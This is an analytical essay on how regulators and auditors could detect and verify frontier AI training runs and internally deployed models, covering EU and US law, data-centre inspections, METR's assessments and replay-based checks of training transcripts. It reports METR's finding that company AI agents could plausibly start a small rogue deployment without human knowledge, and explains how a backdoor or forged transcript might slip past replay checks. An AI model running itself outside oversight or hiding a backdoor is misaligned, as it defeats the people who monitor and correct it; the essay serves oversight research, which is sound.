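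Training alone does not trigger this duty to notify the Commission, because the EU AI Act defines a provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it and places it on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is "placed on the market or put into service". A lab that plans a release may therefore have to notify the Commission during training, but a lab that plans none can train indefinitely without doing so.

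The dispute begins when the lab's own staff start using the model. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model plus the software and tools that make it usable. A company can put a system into service "for own use", but the Act does not apply that phrase to models on their own.

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act covers a model even if the company only uses it internally. It reasons that an AI company using a frontier model for serious work nearly always builds it into a system with access to tools and code, and that using this system in-house puts it into service. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, a model built into a system that has been put into service counts as placed on the market. Apollo concedes that the question remains open.

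Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, researchers at MIT, broadly accept this reasoning in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), but they are less optimistic about what regulators would receive. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires detailed reports on a model's abilities when the model is placed on the market. For a model used only internally, Kwon and Casper expect officials to get mainly a high-level description of the company's safety process, plus reports of serious incidents. But if Recital 97 makes internal use count as placing on the market, the detailed reports should be due too.

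The same recital contains the best argument against Apollo's reading, though recitals only guide courts and do not bind them. According to the recital, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. SSI, which has no product, could plausibly claim to meet these conditions, but OpenAI could hardly do so for a model that writes the code for its next product.

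SSI might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo Research reads this narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled, laboratory-scale work not aimed at a product. On that reading, the exemption might cover a model built to study how neural networks reason, but probably not a superintelligence that a lab hopes to deploy one day. Apollo acknowledges, however, that the Commission could extend the exemption to science on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider.

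The EU rules may not apply to SSI. Even on Apollo's reading, someone has to use the system or its output in the EU, and neither of the offices SSI announced is there.

### Federal proposals and the June 2026 order

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill has no revenue test, and Kwon and Casper show that its two main provisions apply to different companies. Section 4(a) would require everyone developing a sufficiently large AI system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" to take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Section 4(b) would bar developers that had not complied from deploying their systems, and the bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer".

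SSI would arguably have to give the Department of Energy its weights under the first provision, if research inside one company counts as use in interstate commerce. But a ban on release would not affect a lab that does not intend to release anything. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill lacks effective enforcement for systems used only inside the company. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

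Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). That window depends on a release date, so it can't be applied to a model that has none. Lawfare argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. That case shows the government can put pressure on a developer, but the models involved were already available to customers.

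Congress could also override the state laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a later Senate draft that would also override them, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress adopts either draft, how much officials learn about unreleased models will depend on what triggers reporting under the federal law.

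### The circularity argument

Kwon and Casper think that the trouble goes deeper than careless drafting. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers an activity, demands information, and then checks whether the company has complied. They argue that with internal models the regulator cannot get past the first step. In outline:

1. A regulator can demand information from a company only once it has established that the law covers the company.
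2. Whether the law covers the company depends on facts such as how much computing it used in training, what its models can do and how it uses them.
3. When a model stays inside the company, outsiders cannot discover these facts for themselves.
4. The company does not have to volunteer them.
5. So the regulator cannot establish that the law covers the company, and cannot demand the information that would show it.

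The first premise is too strong for the United States. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court let federal officials subpoena a newspaper publisher's records without first proving that the wage law covered the publisher. An agency with subpoena power can often investigate whether a law applies. But a legislature has to grant that power, and SB 53 itself does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand records from a lab that does not report.

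The third premise is only partly true of SSI. People in the field know that it exists, roughly how much money it has raised and who supplies its chips. An official with the legal power to do so could write and ask whether it had started a run above 10^26 operations, much as the Commerce Department did with other developers in its January 2024 survey. The argument is stronger for an unknown lab or a secret project inside a trading firm. Kwon and Casper's own example is of this kind, since officials would have the legal power under the Risk Evaluation Act to demand a developer's weights but might not know whom to ask.

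The fourth premise is the easiest for a legislature to change, because it can require companies to come forward.

### Registration, and rules addressed to companies

Kwon and Casper say New York's registration duty solves part of the problem. A covered company breaks the law if it fails to identify itself. Officials still could not learn from the register which models a company keeps internal, and a missing entry could go unnoticed. Because of the revenue test, the register would also leave out the labs for which it is most needed.

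A legislature could instead apply the rules to companies, based on features that are easier to see than a training run. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already do this in part by using company revenue, but spending would be a better measure for a lab with no sales. The 90-day run on 40,000 H100s takes 86.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $173 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. A rule for any AI developer that spends more than $100 million a year on computing would therefore cover the lab, without anyone first having to count the run's operations. Money raised from investors could serve as a second test, because labs usually announce it.

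Under a company-based rule, officials would no longer need to know anything about a model to establish that the law covers its developer. They could then ask about all of the developer's models, including those it does not plan to release. Such a rule also works better for models that keep changing, because the duty to report does not depend on deciding when one model ends and the next begins. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day. By March its abilities may be quite different, although the company never judged any single change large enough to report. SSI's models may be an extreme case, if the speculation that they adjust their weights while in use is correct.

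A spending test would have problems mostly in unusual cases. It would cover carmakers and drug companies whose AI poses no comparable danger, unless it excluded specialised systems. It could miss a lab that received free computing from an investor, so it would have to count the market value of the machines and not just the amount invoiced. A lab could also divide its spending between several companies, so the affiliate rule would still matter.

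Internal use also needs a clearer definition. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both refer to using a model "extensively internally" without saying how much use that is. Kwon and Casper suggest asking what the system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Alternatively, the law could set a threshold for the total computing used to run the model. This is a cruder measure of danger, but a cloud provider's records could help to check it, whereas the first test depends on the lab's own description. The computing threshold therefore seems better for a lab as private as SSI.

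### The case against wider duties

A model with no outside users cannot help a stranger make a weapon, and its developer can switch it off without disrupting customers' businesses. That is a reason to regulate release more strictly than research. But an unreleased model can still be stolen or escape its developer's control. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give internal models more access and fewer safeguards than the versions they sell. The California Legislature recognized these risks when it defined catastrophic risk to include a model's development, storage and internal use.

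Wider reporting duties could also discourage useful work, since researchers try many things that fail and regulating each experiment would slow them down. The Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. This is a good argument for a high threshold but a weak one for a revenue test, because a lab that can afford 10^26 operations is not small in any relevant sense. The Commerce Department estimated that its own quarterly reports would take each company only a few hundred hours a year.

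Leaks are a more serious concern. A file listing every unreleased frontier model, with its abilities and location, would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and a lab whose only asset is its research has more to lose from a leak than one with customers. The risk grows with the amount of detail reported. A thief would learn little from a notice that a run above 10^26 operations has begun, but stealing a copy of the weights from a government server would give them the model itself. Labs could also move their training abroad, although they would need somewhere with enough chips and power.

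## Government inspectors and outside auditors

If a law required SSI to report its training runs, officials would still have to check whether the reports were true. They could send inspectors with the legal power to examine machines and records, or rely on private auditors, who usually get access because the lab has agreed to it.

### Inspecting a training cluster

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. The paper is about treaties between states, but many of its methods would also suit a government checking a domestic company. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately, whereas most of the other methods they survey need years of research.

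Suppose inspectors visit a building with 80,000 H100s. The lab has declared one 90-day run on half of them, totalling 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

The inspectors would start by counting chips. H100s usually come eight to a server, so the declared 80,000 chips should fill 10,000 servers. The inspectors would only need to open a random sample. If 1% of the servers differed from the declaration, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951). The inspectors would then match serial numbers with the chip maker's invoices and the delivery records. If the invoices listed 90,000 chips, the owner would have to explain where the other 10,000 went.

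A chip count shows only what was in the building on the day of the visit, not what was there a month earlier or what the lab bought through another company. Invoices are also less useful for the TPUs that SSI was using in 2025. Google installs many of these chips in its own data centres without selling them to an outside customer, so inspectors would have to ask the factories about those.

Next come the job schedules. A large cluster runs a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines and records when each job started and stopped. Over 90 days, 80,000 chips provide 172.8 million chip-hours, and the inspectors can see how much of that the schedule explains. The result might look like this:

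| Use shown in the schedule | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training run | 86.4 |
| Inference and small experiments | 70.0 |
| Repairs and idle time | 10.0 |
| No explanation | 6.4 |
| Total | 172.8 |

At 34% utilisation, the 6.4 million unexplained chip-hours yield about 7.7 × 10^24 operations, too few for a second run above 10^26. Scher and Thiergart call this approach compute accounting, in which the owner shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. But the 70 million chip-hours labelled as inference and experiments would yield 8.5 × 10^25 operations at 34% utilisation, a little below the threshold, and would cross it at just over 40%. The inspectors therefore need to know whether those jobs really were inference and experiments, and the schedule contains only the labels that somebody typed in. Repeating a sample of the jobs would test the labels. The owner also controls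 the scheduler and could edit its records.

Electricity bills are harder to edit because they come from the utility, which has no obvious reason to help the lab. If a busy server draws 6 kilowatts more than an idle one, 5,000 busy servers add 30 megawatts, or about 65 million kilowatt-hours over 90 days. An owner who claimed that half the building had been idle would struggle to explain that bill. However, inspectors can't use power records to distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one, and some data centres generate their own electricity. At those sites, inspectors would need fuel receipts, which the lab or its host would probably keep.

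Interviews can reveal things that no record on site contains. Inspectors might ask researchers which of the lab's models they consider the best, ask the finance staff which data centres they pay, and compare the answers with the declaration. An engineer might mention a cluster in another state, which inspectors could not have discovered by opening servers. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims. But a lab can keep its teams ignorant of each other's work, and employees who own shares have the same reason as outside investors to keep quiet. Interviews mostly produce leads that someone then has to follow up.

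Before leaving, the inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on the racks and cameras at the exits. These would show that the declared chips stayed in the building between visits, but not what they computed. Seals also hinder repairs, which big clusters need constantly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from hardware faults. At that rate, a building with 80,000 chips would have nearly 40 a day. The inspectors would have to let technicians break seals, then check the repair log against the parts on their next visit.

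Finally, the inspectors can recalculate the declared total. They have the number of chips and the hours, and they can ask for the utilisation the lab measured during the run. They can make a second estimate from the model's size and the number of training tokens, which they can also request. A trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, within 3% of the hardware figure. Because the two figures rest on different records, a lab would have to falsify both sets consistently to understate the run. Even if the figures matched exactly, the inspectors could not tell from them what was in the training data.

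### What a visit would miss

A successful inspection confirms the declaration for only one building. A lab with another 40,000 chips elsewhere would still pass. Scher and Thiergart are particularly worried about distributed training, in which machines at several sites work on one model. Eight sites with 5,000 chips each would together match the declared run, yet each might look too small to inspect. This is partly why they prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres.

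Inspectors can also arrive too late. Much of the evidence is in logs, which a lab may delete within weeks to save space. Inspectors who visit six months after the run could confirm that the chips exist but little else, so any inspection law would need to specify which logs a lab must keep and for how long.

### Who has the right to look

In the United States, Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, could already support government inspections. It lets the president inspect any person's records and "premises or property" when necessary to administer the Act. The president can also require companies to keep records and can take sworn testimony. Together, these powers cover nearly everything inspectors would want to do. Officials must first define the purpose of the inspection and make sure no other agency already has the data. The Commerce Department's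 2024 survey used only the power to demand information.

"Any person" includes the company that hosts the machines. If SSI rents from Google, inspectors could count servers and read meters on Google's premises without entering SSI's offices, although they would probably need SSI's help to understand the jobs.

A company could still refuse to let inspectors in. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business doesn't consent to a visit. They can get one without evidence of an offence by showing that they chose the business under a neutral plan, which for AI might mean visiting every cluster above a certain size. The Court has made exceptions for closely regulated trades such as selling firearms, but AI development isn't regulated nearly as closely.

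Politics seems a bigger obstacle than the warrant. Section 705 is one of the parts of the Act that expire unless Congress renews them, and a president who prefers voluntary cooperation, as Trump did in his June 2026 order, may never use it.

In the EU, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has the power to investigate. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents and information from a model's provider. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an interface, or request the source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a provider that refuses access or gives misleading answers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.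 For a lab with no revenue the maximum is €15 million, which SSI could easily afford. Neither article provides for entering a data centre. Both apply only to providers, and it is doubtful that a lab that keeps its models in-house counts as one.

Government testers have even less power. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test frontier models under agreements with the developers, and neither can compel a lab to take part. Their access can be limited. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also note that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

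More time with the model would improve the tests but do little to verify a training run. Testers can find out what a model is able to do by giving it tasks, but they can't tell from the tasks how many operations went into training it or whether the lab withheld a better model.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has been doing something similar with uranium and plutonium for decades. Countries declare what they hold, and inspectors check the books against the material. The central sum is

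unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The chip-hour accounts work on the same principle. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a country to make a bomb. It times its inspections so that it would notice a loss of that size before the country could finish a bomb. It inspects plutonium that has already been separated from spent fuel about once a month.

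A regulator could set a timetable for inspecting computing facilities. At 34% utilisation, 80,000 H100s take 43 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a lab could start and finish such a run between quarterly inspections. Inspectors would have to come more often, or rely on logs and cameras to monitor the time between visits.

The IAEA has also missed nuclear activities that a country did not declare. During the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre, while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept it. Officials who visited only the clusters that labs had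 declared could similarly miss training runs on undeclared clusters.

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical evidence that training runs don't leave. They can weigh the same plutonium again a year later, and nuclear work also contaminates its surroundings. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and found signs that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Training leaves no such contamination, and a chip-hour leaves nothing to measure afterwards. Once a run has ended and the lab has moved the weights elsewhere, the cluster looks exactly as it would after 90 days of inference.

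Inspectors can also infer less about purpose from AI chips than from nuclear material. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so inspectors can learn a good deal about what the material is for by measuring its enrichment. The same H100 chip can be used to train a model and, hours later, to run one for customers. AI inspectors would therefore depend much more on records made during the training run, and on the honesty of whoever made them.

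A national government does have one advantage over the IAEA. It can inspect a company on its own territory without negotiating a treaty first.

### What auditors could say at four levels of assurance

Private auditors could do some of this work without new legislation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. It also calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing and its internal use of AI. Otherwise, an auditor might give a good report on the safest product without seeing a riskier model elsewhere in the company.

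| Level | Main access | What the auditor could say about training and internal use | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks of testing one system, plus the company's statements about training | The company says it trained the model in this way, and tests found no glaring problem | Any undisclosed run or deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Months of work, with samples of training logs, records of computing and staff interviews | The sampled records match the company's account of its training and internal controls | Runs outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
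| High | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models and compute accounts | No undisclosed run exceeded the agreed threshold | Collusion between several parties, compromised monitoring or chips |
| Very high | Continuous checks by several teams, surprise visits, tests of the hardware itself | Even fairly small hidden runs and inference jobs are very unlikely | Wholly new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in cryptography |

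An auditor needs high assurance to state that no undisclosed run exceeded the threshold, which is the statement a regulator most wants. At the two levels below that, an auditor can find mistakes and sloppiness but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. An auditor with moderate assurance may have seen computing records but still can't rule out a secret run.

Even a finding of high assurance would need a qualification for a lab like SSI. Such assurance can fail if several parties collude or if someone has tampered with the chips, and SSI's suppliers, Google and Nvidia, both have a financial stake in the lab. An auditor who relied on the host's power meters would still be trusting a conflicted provider. Bills from the electric utility would help, since it is less likely to have a stake in SSI.

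Brundage and colleagues say limited assurance is already achievable, and they expected moderate assurance to become so in early to mid-2026. They thought high assurance might be possible in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. The 2027 dates look optimistic, because Brundage and colleagues also call high assurance at least very difficult today and very high assurance infeasible.

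Cost is a weaker argument against audits. One set of estimates, presented as very uncertain, puts a limited audit at $300,000 to $600,000, a moderate one at $1 million or more, and the higher levels at several million dollars a year. A $5 million audit would add less than 3% to the roughly $173 million cost of the 90-day run.

An auditor could check a claim such as "We trained one model above 10^26 operations between January and March, on these machines," even if nobody agrees on how dangerous the model is. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims about safety that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to expecting an auditor to certify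 a model as safe, but a much weaker objection to an audit of computing.

### METR's assessments in 2026

The non-profit METR has carried out several assessments of AI companies in 2026, on quite different terms. They mostly covered the risk of losing control of AI, not the size of training runs, but they show how much a voluntary assessor can see and publish.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem), and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one, but couldn't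 have made it highly robust.

METR organised the exercise around companies instead of product releases, so the same format could work for a lab that releases nothing. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. They could, however, redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR reported a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved its own information for publication, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

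METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it says this influenced both the terms and its own decisions. It didn't push back on many redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These compromises seem reasonable for a pilot, but an inspector with a warrant would not have to make them.

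METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report was smaller. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments.

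According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the risk report disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that the company has no plans to ship. A risk report can evidently cover an unreleased model, but reviewers who see only the report have to take the company's word that it lists every model that matters.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. For the same reason, an auditor might confirm the exact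 size of a training run but be unable to publish it.

Even so, Anthropic did not control METR's conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

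### Who pays, who can leave and who approves the text

Google's stake in SSI casts doubt on it as a witness, but auditors can have conflicts of interest too. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts, and Congress responded by creating a board to supervise company auditors. Brundage and colleagues would like a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

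Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving to or from the industry. Standard terms would stop a lab from shopping around for a lenient auditor. At high assurance levels, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. A levy on all large developers could fund the audits, with a public body assigning an auditor to each developer.

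METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens (free use of their models). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need lab fees to survive. Outsiders would still want to know whether any large donor owns shares in a lab. METR also depends on the labs for access.

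METR has criticised its hosts despite that dependence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic widened METR's access in October. This is some evidence that a critical report does not have to end the relationship, but it comes from one company, perhaps the one most eager to look open.

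The October arrangement is the most generous so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. It cites computing and training information as examples of what the company can't publish but could show an evaluator. A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), reports that the team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The company has given up its veto over publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

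METR's researchers have less secure access than bank examiners, whom banks are legally required to admit. They are at Anthropic by invitation, and no statute would stop the company from withdrawing it, though doing so would hurt its reputation.

Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This rule is good but hard to apply, as the case of another Anthropic evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, shows. In December 2025, Accenture announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture has about $70 billion in annual revenue, so it hardly depends on one AI company, but it has a business reason to want customers to trust Claude. This conflict is milder than an investor's, but readers of Accenture's findings should know about it.

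### An audit of Safe Superintelligence

Inspectors with legal powers could examine the chips, schedules and electricity bills behind SSI's training runs, and question the people involved, whether or not SSI ever releases or sells anything. But they would need a law that covers the lab or its host, and a government willing to use it.

A private auditor needs the lab's consent, which matters more when the lab has no product. According to METR's list of evaluations, METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without either company's involvement. It could do this because anyone could obtain the models. Nobody can test an SSI model this way until SSI releases one.

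SSI also has fewer reasons to consent. Brundage and colleagues hope to encourage audits partly through government procurement and insurance, but a lab that sells nothing has no government contracts to lose and no customers whose claims an insurer might have to pay. All four companies in METR's spring assessment offer AI models or products to the public, so they have users and regulators to reassure.

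SSI might refuse an assessment in good faith. Assessments take staff time away from research, and they take a larger share of it at a small lab. Charnock and colleagues also raise the possibility that evaluators who work with several companies will inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. A lab whose whole value lies in unpublished ideas has reason to worry that auditors are targets for thieves. In 2026 attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they got no sensitive information.

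Still, SSI gave Nvidia "rare access" before Nvidia invested, which shows that confidential access is possible. Companies considering a takeover often use "clean rooms" for this, where a few people examine secret material and keep it from colleagues who could exploit it. But Nvidia was a prospective investor with no duty to tell the public what it found, and it can't serve as an independent witness now that it owns part of SSI.

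It is unclear whether SSI has accepted an assessment by anyone without a financial interest. METR's list contains no work on the company, but the list does not cover other evaluators or unpublished work. SSI also did not sign the White House accord of September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google and Nvidia signed only for themselves, so their signatures do not bind SSI.

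SSI's investors may have the most influence. A fund could require an independent audit before investing a billion dollars, much as lenders require audited accounts, and a cloud company could do the same before providing tens of thousands of chips. But they would also have to want a regulator to see the results, and an investor who learns that a run has crossed a legal threshold may prefer to keep that private. A government could avoid this problem by requiring the audit and having the auditor report to officials as well as to the board.

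The audit could also be much narrower than the ones METR has done. To check the size and dates of a run, an auditor needs the chip count, the job schedule, the power records, the model's size and the number of training tokens. It doesn't need to read the code or know what makes SSI's method different. Some of those numbers are sensitive, but SSI would reveal far less than it apparently showed Nvidia.

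## Checking a training run by repeating samples of it

An auditor can estimate the size of a run from chip counts, job schedules and electricity bills, but these records don't show what the chips computed. If the lab has kept the right records, a verifier can find out by redoing a few minutes of the declared training on a trusted machine and checking whether the results match the lab's.

### From the chip's memory to the lab's records

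Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a full design for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, each AI chip's built-in software pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. It stores a fingerprint of the copy (a cryptographic hash). Nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint, but it would no longer match if the lab altered even one of them.
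2. The lab keeps a transcript of every run. This contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the full set of weights saved along the way.
3. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of who owns them, checks them for tampering and reads the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the lab must show which weights match it and which run produced them. The verifier tests the transcript by repeating pieces of it, then checks whether the run broke any rules.

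If the chips saved fingerprints on a fixed schedule, a lab could load harmless weights just before each save. A large model is spread across many chips, so each fingerprint covers only a fragment of it. But a fragment contains millions of numbers, so a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

The inspector doesn't need to check many chips. Shavit considers an owner of 100,000 H100s that each save a fingerprint about every ten days, with training runs limited to 1.27 × 10^26 operations. Checking around 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of finding one that took part in a forbidden run. This figure applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a fingerprint saved before a run crossed the limit isn't incriminating.

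The design works only if the verifier can tell a true transcript from a forged one, which Shavit left as an open problem.

### Replaying a segment

In each training step, the model processes a batch of data and a program called the optimiser adjusts the weights. A segment is the series of steps, perhaps 100, between two checkpoints. To replay a segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, runs the declared steps on the declared data, and compares the result with the lab's next checkpoint.

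*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) saves the weights along with the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the training data. Without all of these, a verifier who repeats a segment of training could get a different result even if the developer was honest.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved:

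error = distance between the replayed and recorded endpoints ÷ average distance of the two endpoints from the start

If both endpoints are about 10 units from the start and 0.1 units from each other, the error is 1%. The verifier accepts a segment if its error is below a chosen tolerance. In one test, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, and secretly added 5% extra data from GitHub to a single segment. They detected the addition by replaying that segment.

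Replay also helps work out how much computation a run used. Once the verifier has confirmed the model's design and the amount of data in each step, it can calculate the operations per step and multiply by the number of steps, without needing the cloud provider's estimate of utilisation.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a fraction p of the lab's records is false. The chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

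1 − (1 − p)^k

As with the inspectors' sample of servers, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false record if 1% of the records are false. If 0.1% are false, the chance is 26%.

The formula assumes that the verifier chooses segments at random and that the lab cannot predict the choice. The lab must therefore commit to its records before the segments are chosen, by handing over hashes of them. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) then chooses the segments using a number that didn't exist when the lab committed, such as the hash of the next block on a public blockchain.

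The 95% also depends on the comparison recognising every false segment that is checked. If it misses half of them, the 95% falls to 78%. If the lab keeps every change within the tolerance, no number of checks will detect the changes. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) makes a similar point about multi-step AI workflows whose outputs vary between executions.

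The number of false records depends on what the lab is hiding. A lab that declares twice as much training as it did has to invent about half its records, so ten checks would almost certainly expose it. But a lab can plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off) with very little data. If the planted data affects one segment in 10,000, then 300 checks will miss it 97% of the time. Checking later segments won't reveal the backdoor either, because they follow correctly from the altered weights.

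Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching cheating by checking unusual-looking steps more often, such as those with a sudden change in the model's error. Audits designed to catch altered learning rates took 49% or 67% less time than random ones. But steps the trainer had skipped didn't look unusual, and audits for them took 38% longer than random ones. The trainer also records the figures used to identify unusual steps, so a careful cheat could smooth them.

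### How a lab might forge a transcript

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced replay as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model, for example in a dispute over who owns it. They counted a forgery as successful only if it took less computing than the original training. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later researchers showed that such forgeries were possible.

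A regulator faces a harder problem. The lab has really trained a model and wants to lie about how, and it may be willing to spend more on the lie than it spent on the training. Choi and colleagues call a method that would catch such a lab proof-of-training-data. They suggest defences against several kinds of forgery:

- A lab could join the beginning of an innocent run to the end of a forbidden one. Only the segment at the join is false, so random replay would probably miss it, but the weights usually jump there.
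- It could claim that its "random" starting weights happened to be close to the finished model. To prevent this, the lab must generate them from a short number, called a seed, using a public formula. Shavit notes that this would also stop a lab from presenting one long run as several short ones.
- It could invent data that pushes the weights where it wants them. The defence is to calculate the seed from the data itself and use it to set the order of training. Changing one character then reshuffles everything.

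Choi and colleagues also found a test that a verifier can apply to every segment with little compute. Just after a model has trained on a piece of text, it predicts that text unusually well, and the effect then fades. A verifier can therefore test whether each checkpoint was recently trained on the data that the lab declared for it. When run on 1% of the data, this test and the check on the data order together add about 1.3% to the compute used for training. The test can't reveal data the lab left out of its declaration, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for, so only replay can find such data.

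These defences are still rules of thumb, with no proof of security. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) attacks several methods with small, targeted changes to training that the checks were likely to tolerate. Choi and colleagues' method and proof-of-learning each failed in at least one setting. Su and colleagues' own method compares gradients, the calculated directions in which the weights should move, and none of the attacks they tried got past it. But they don't claim that it catches deviations that barely change the gradients.

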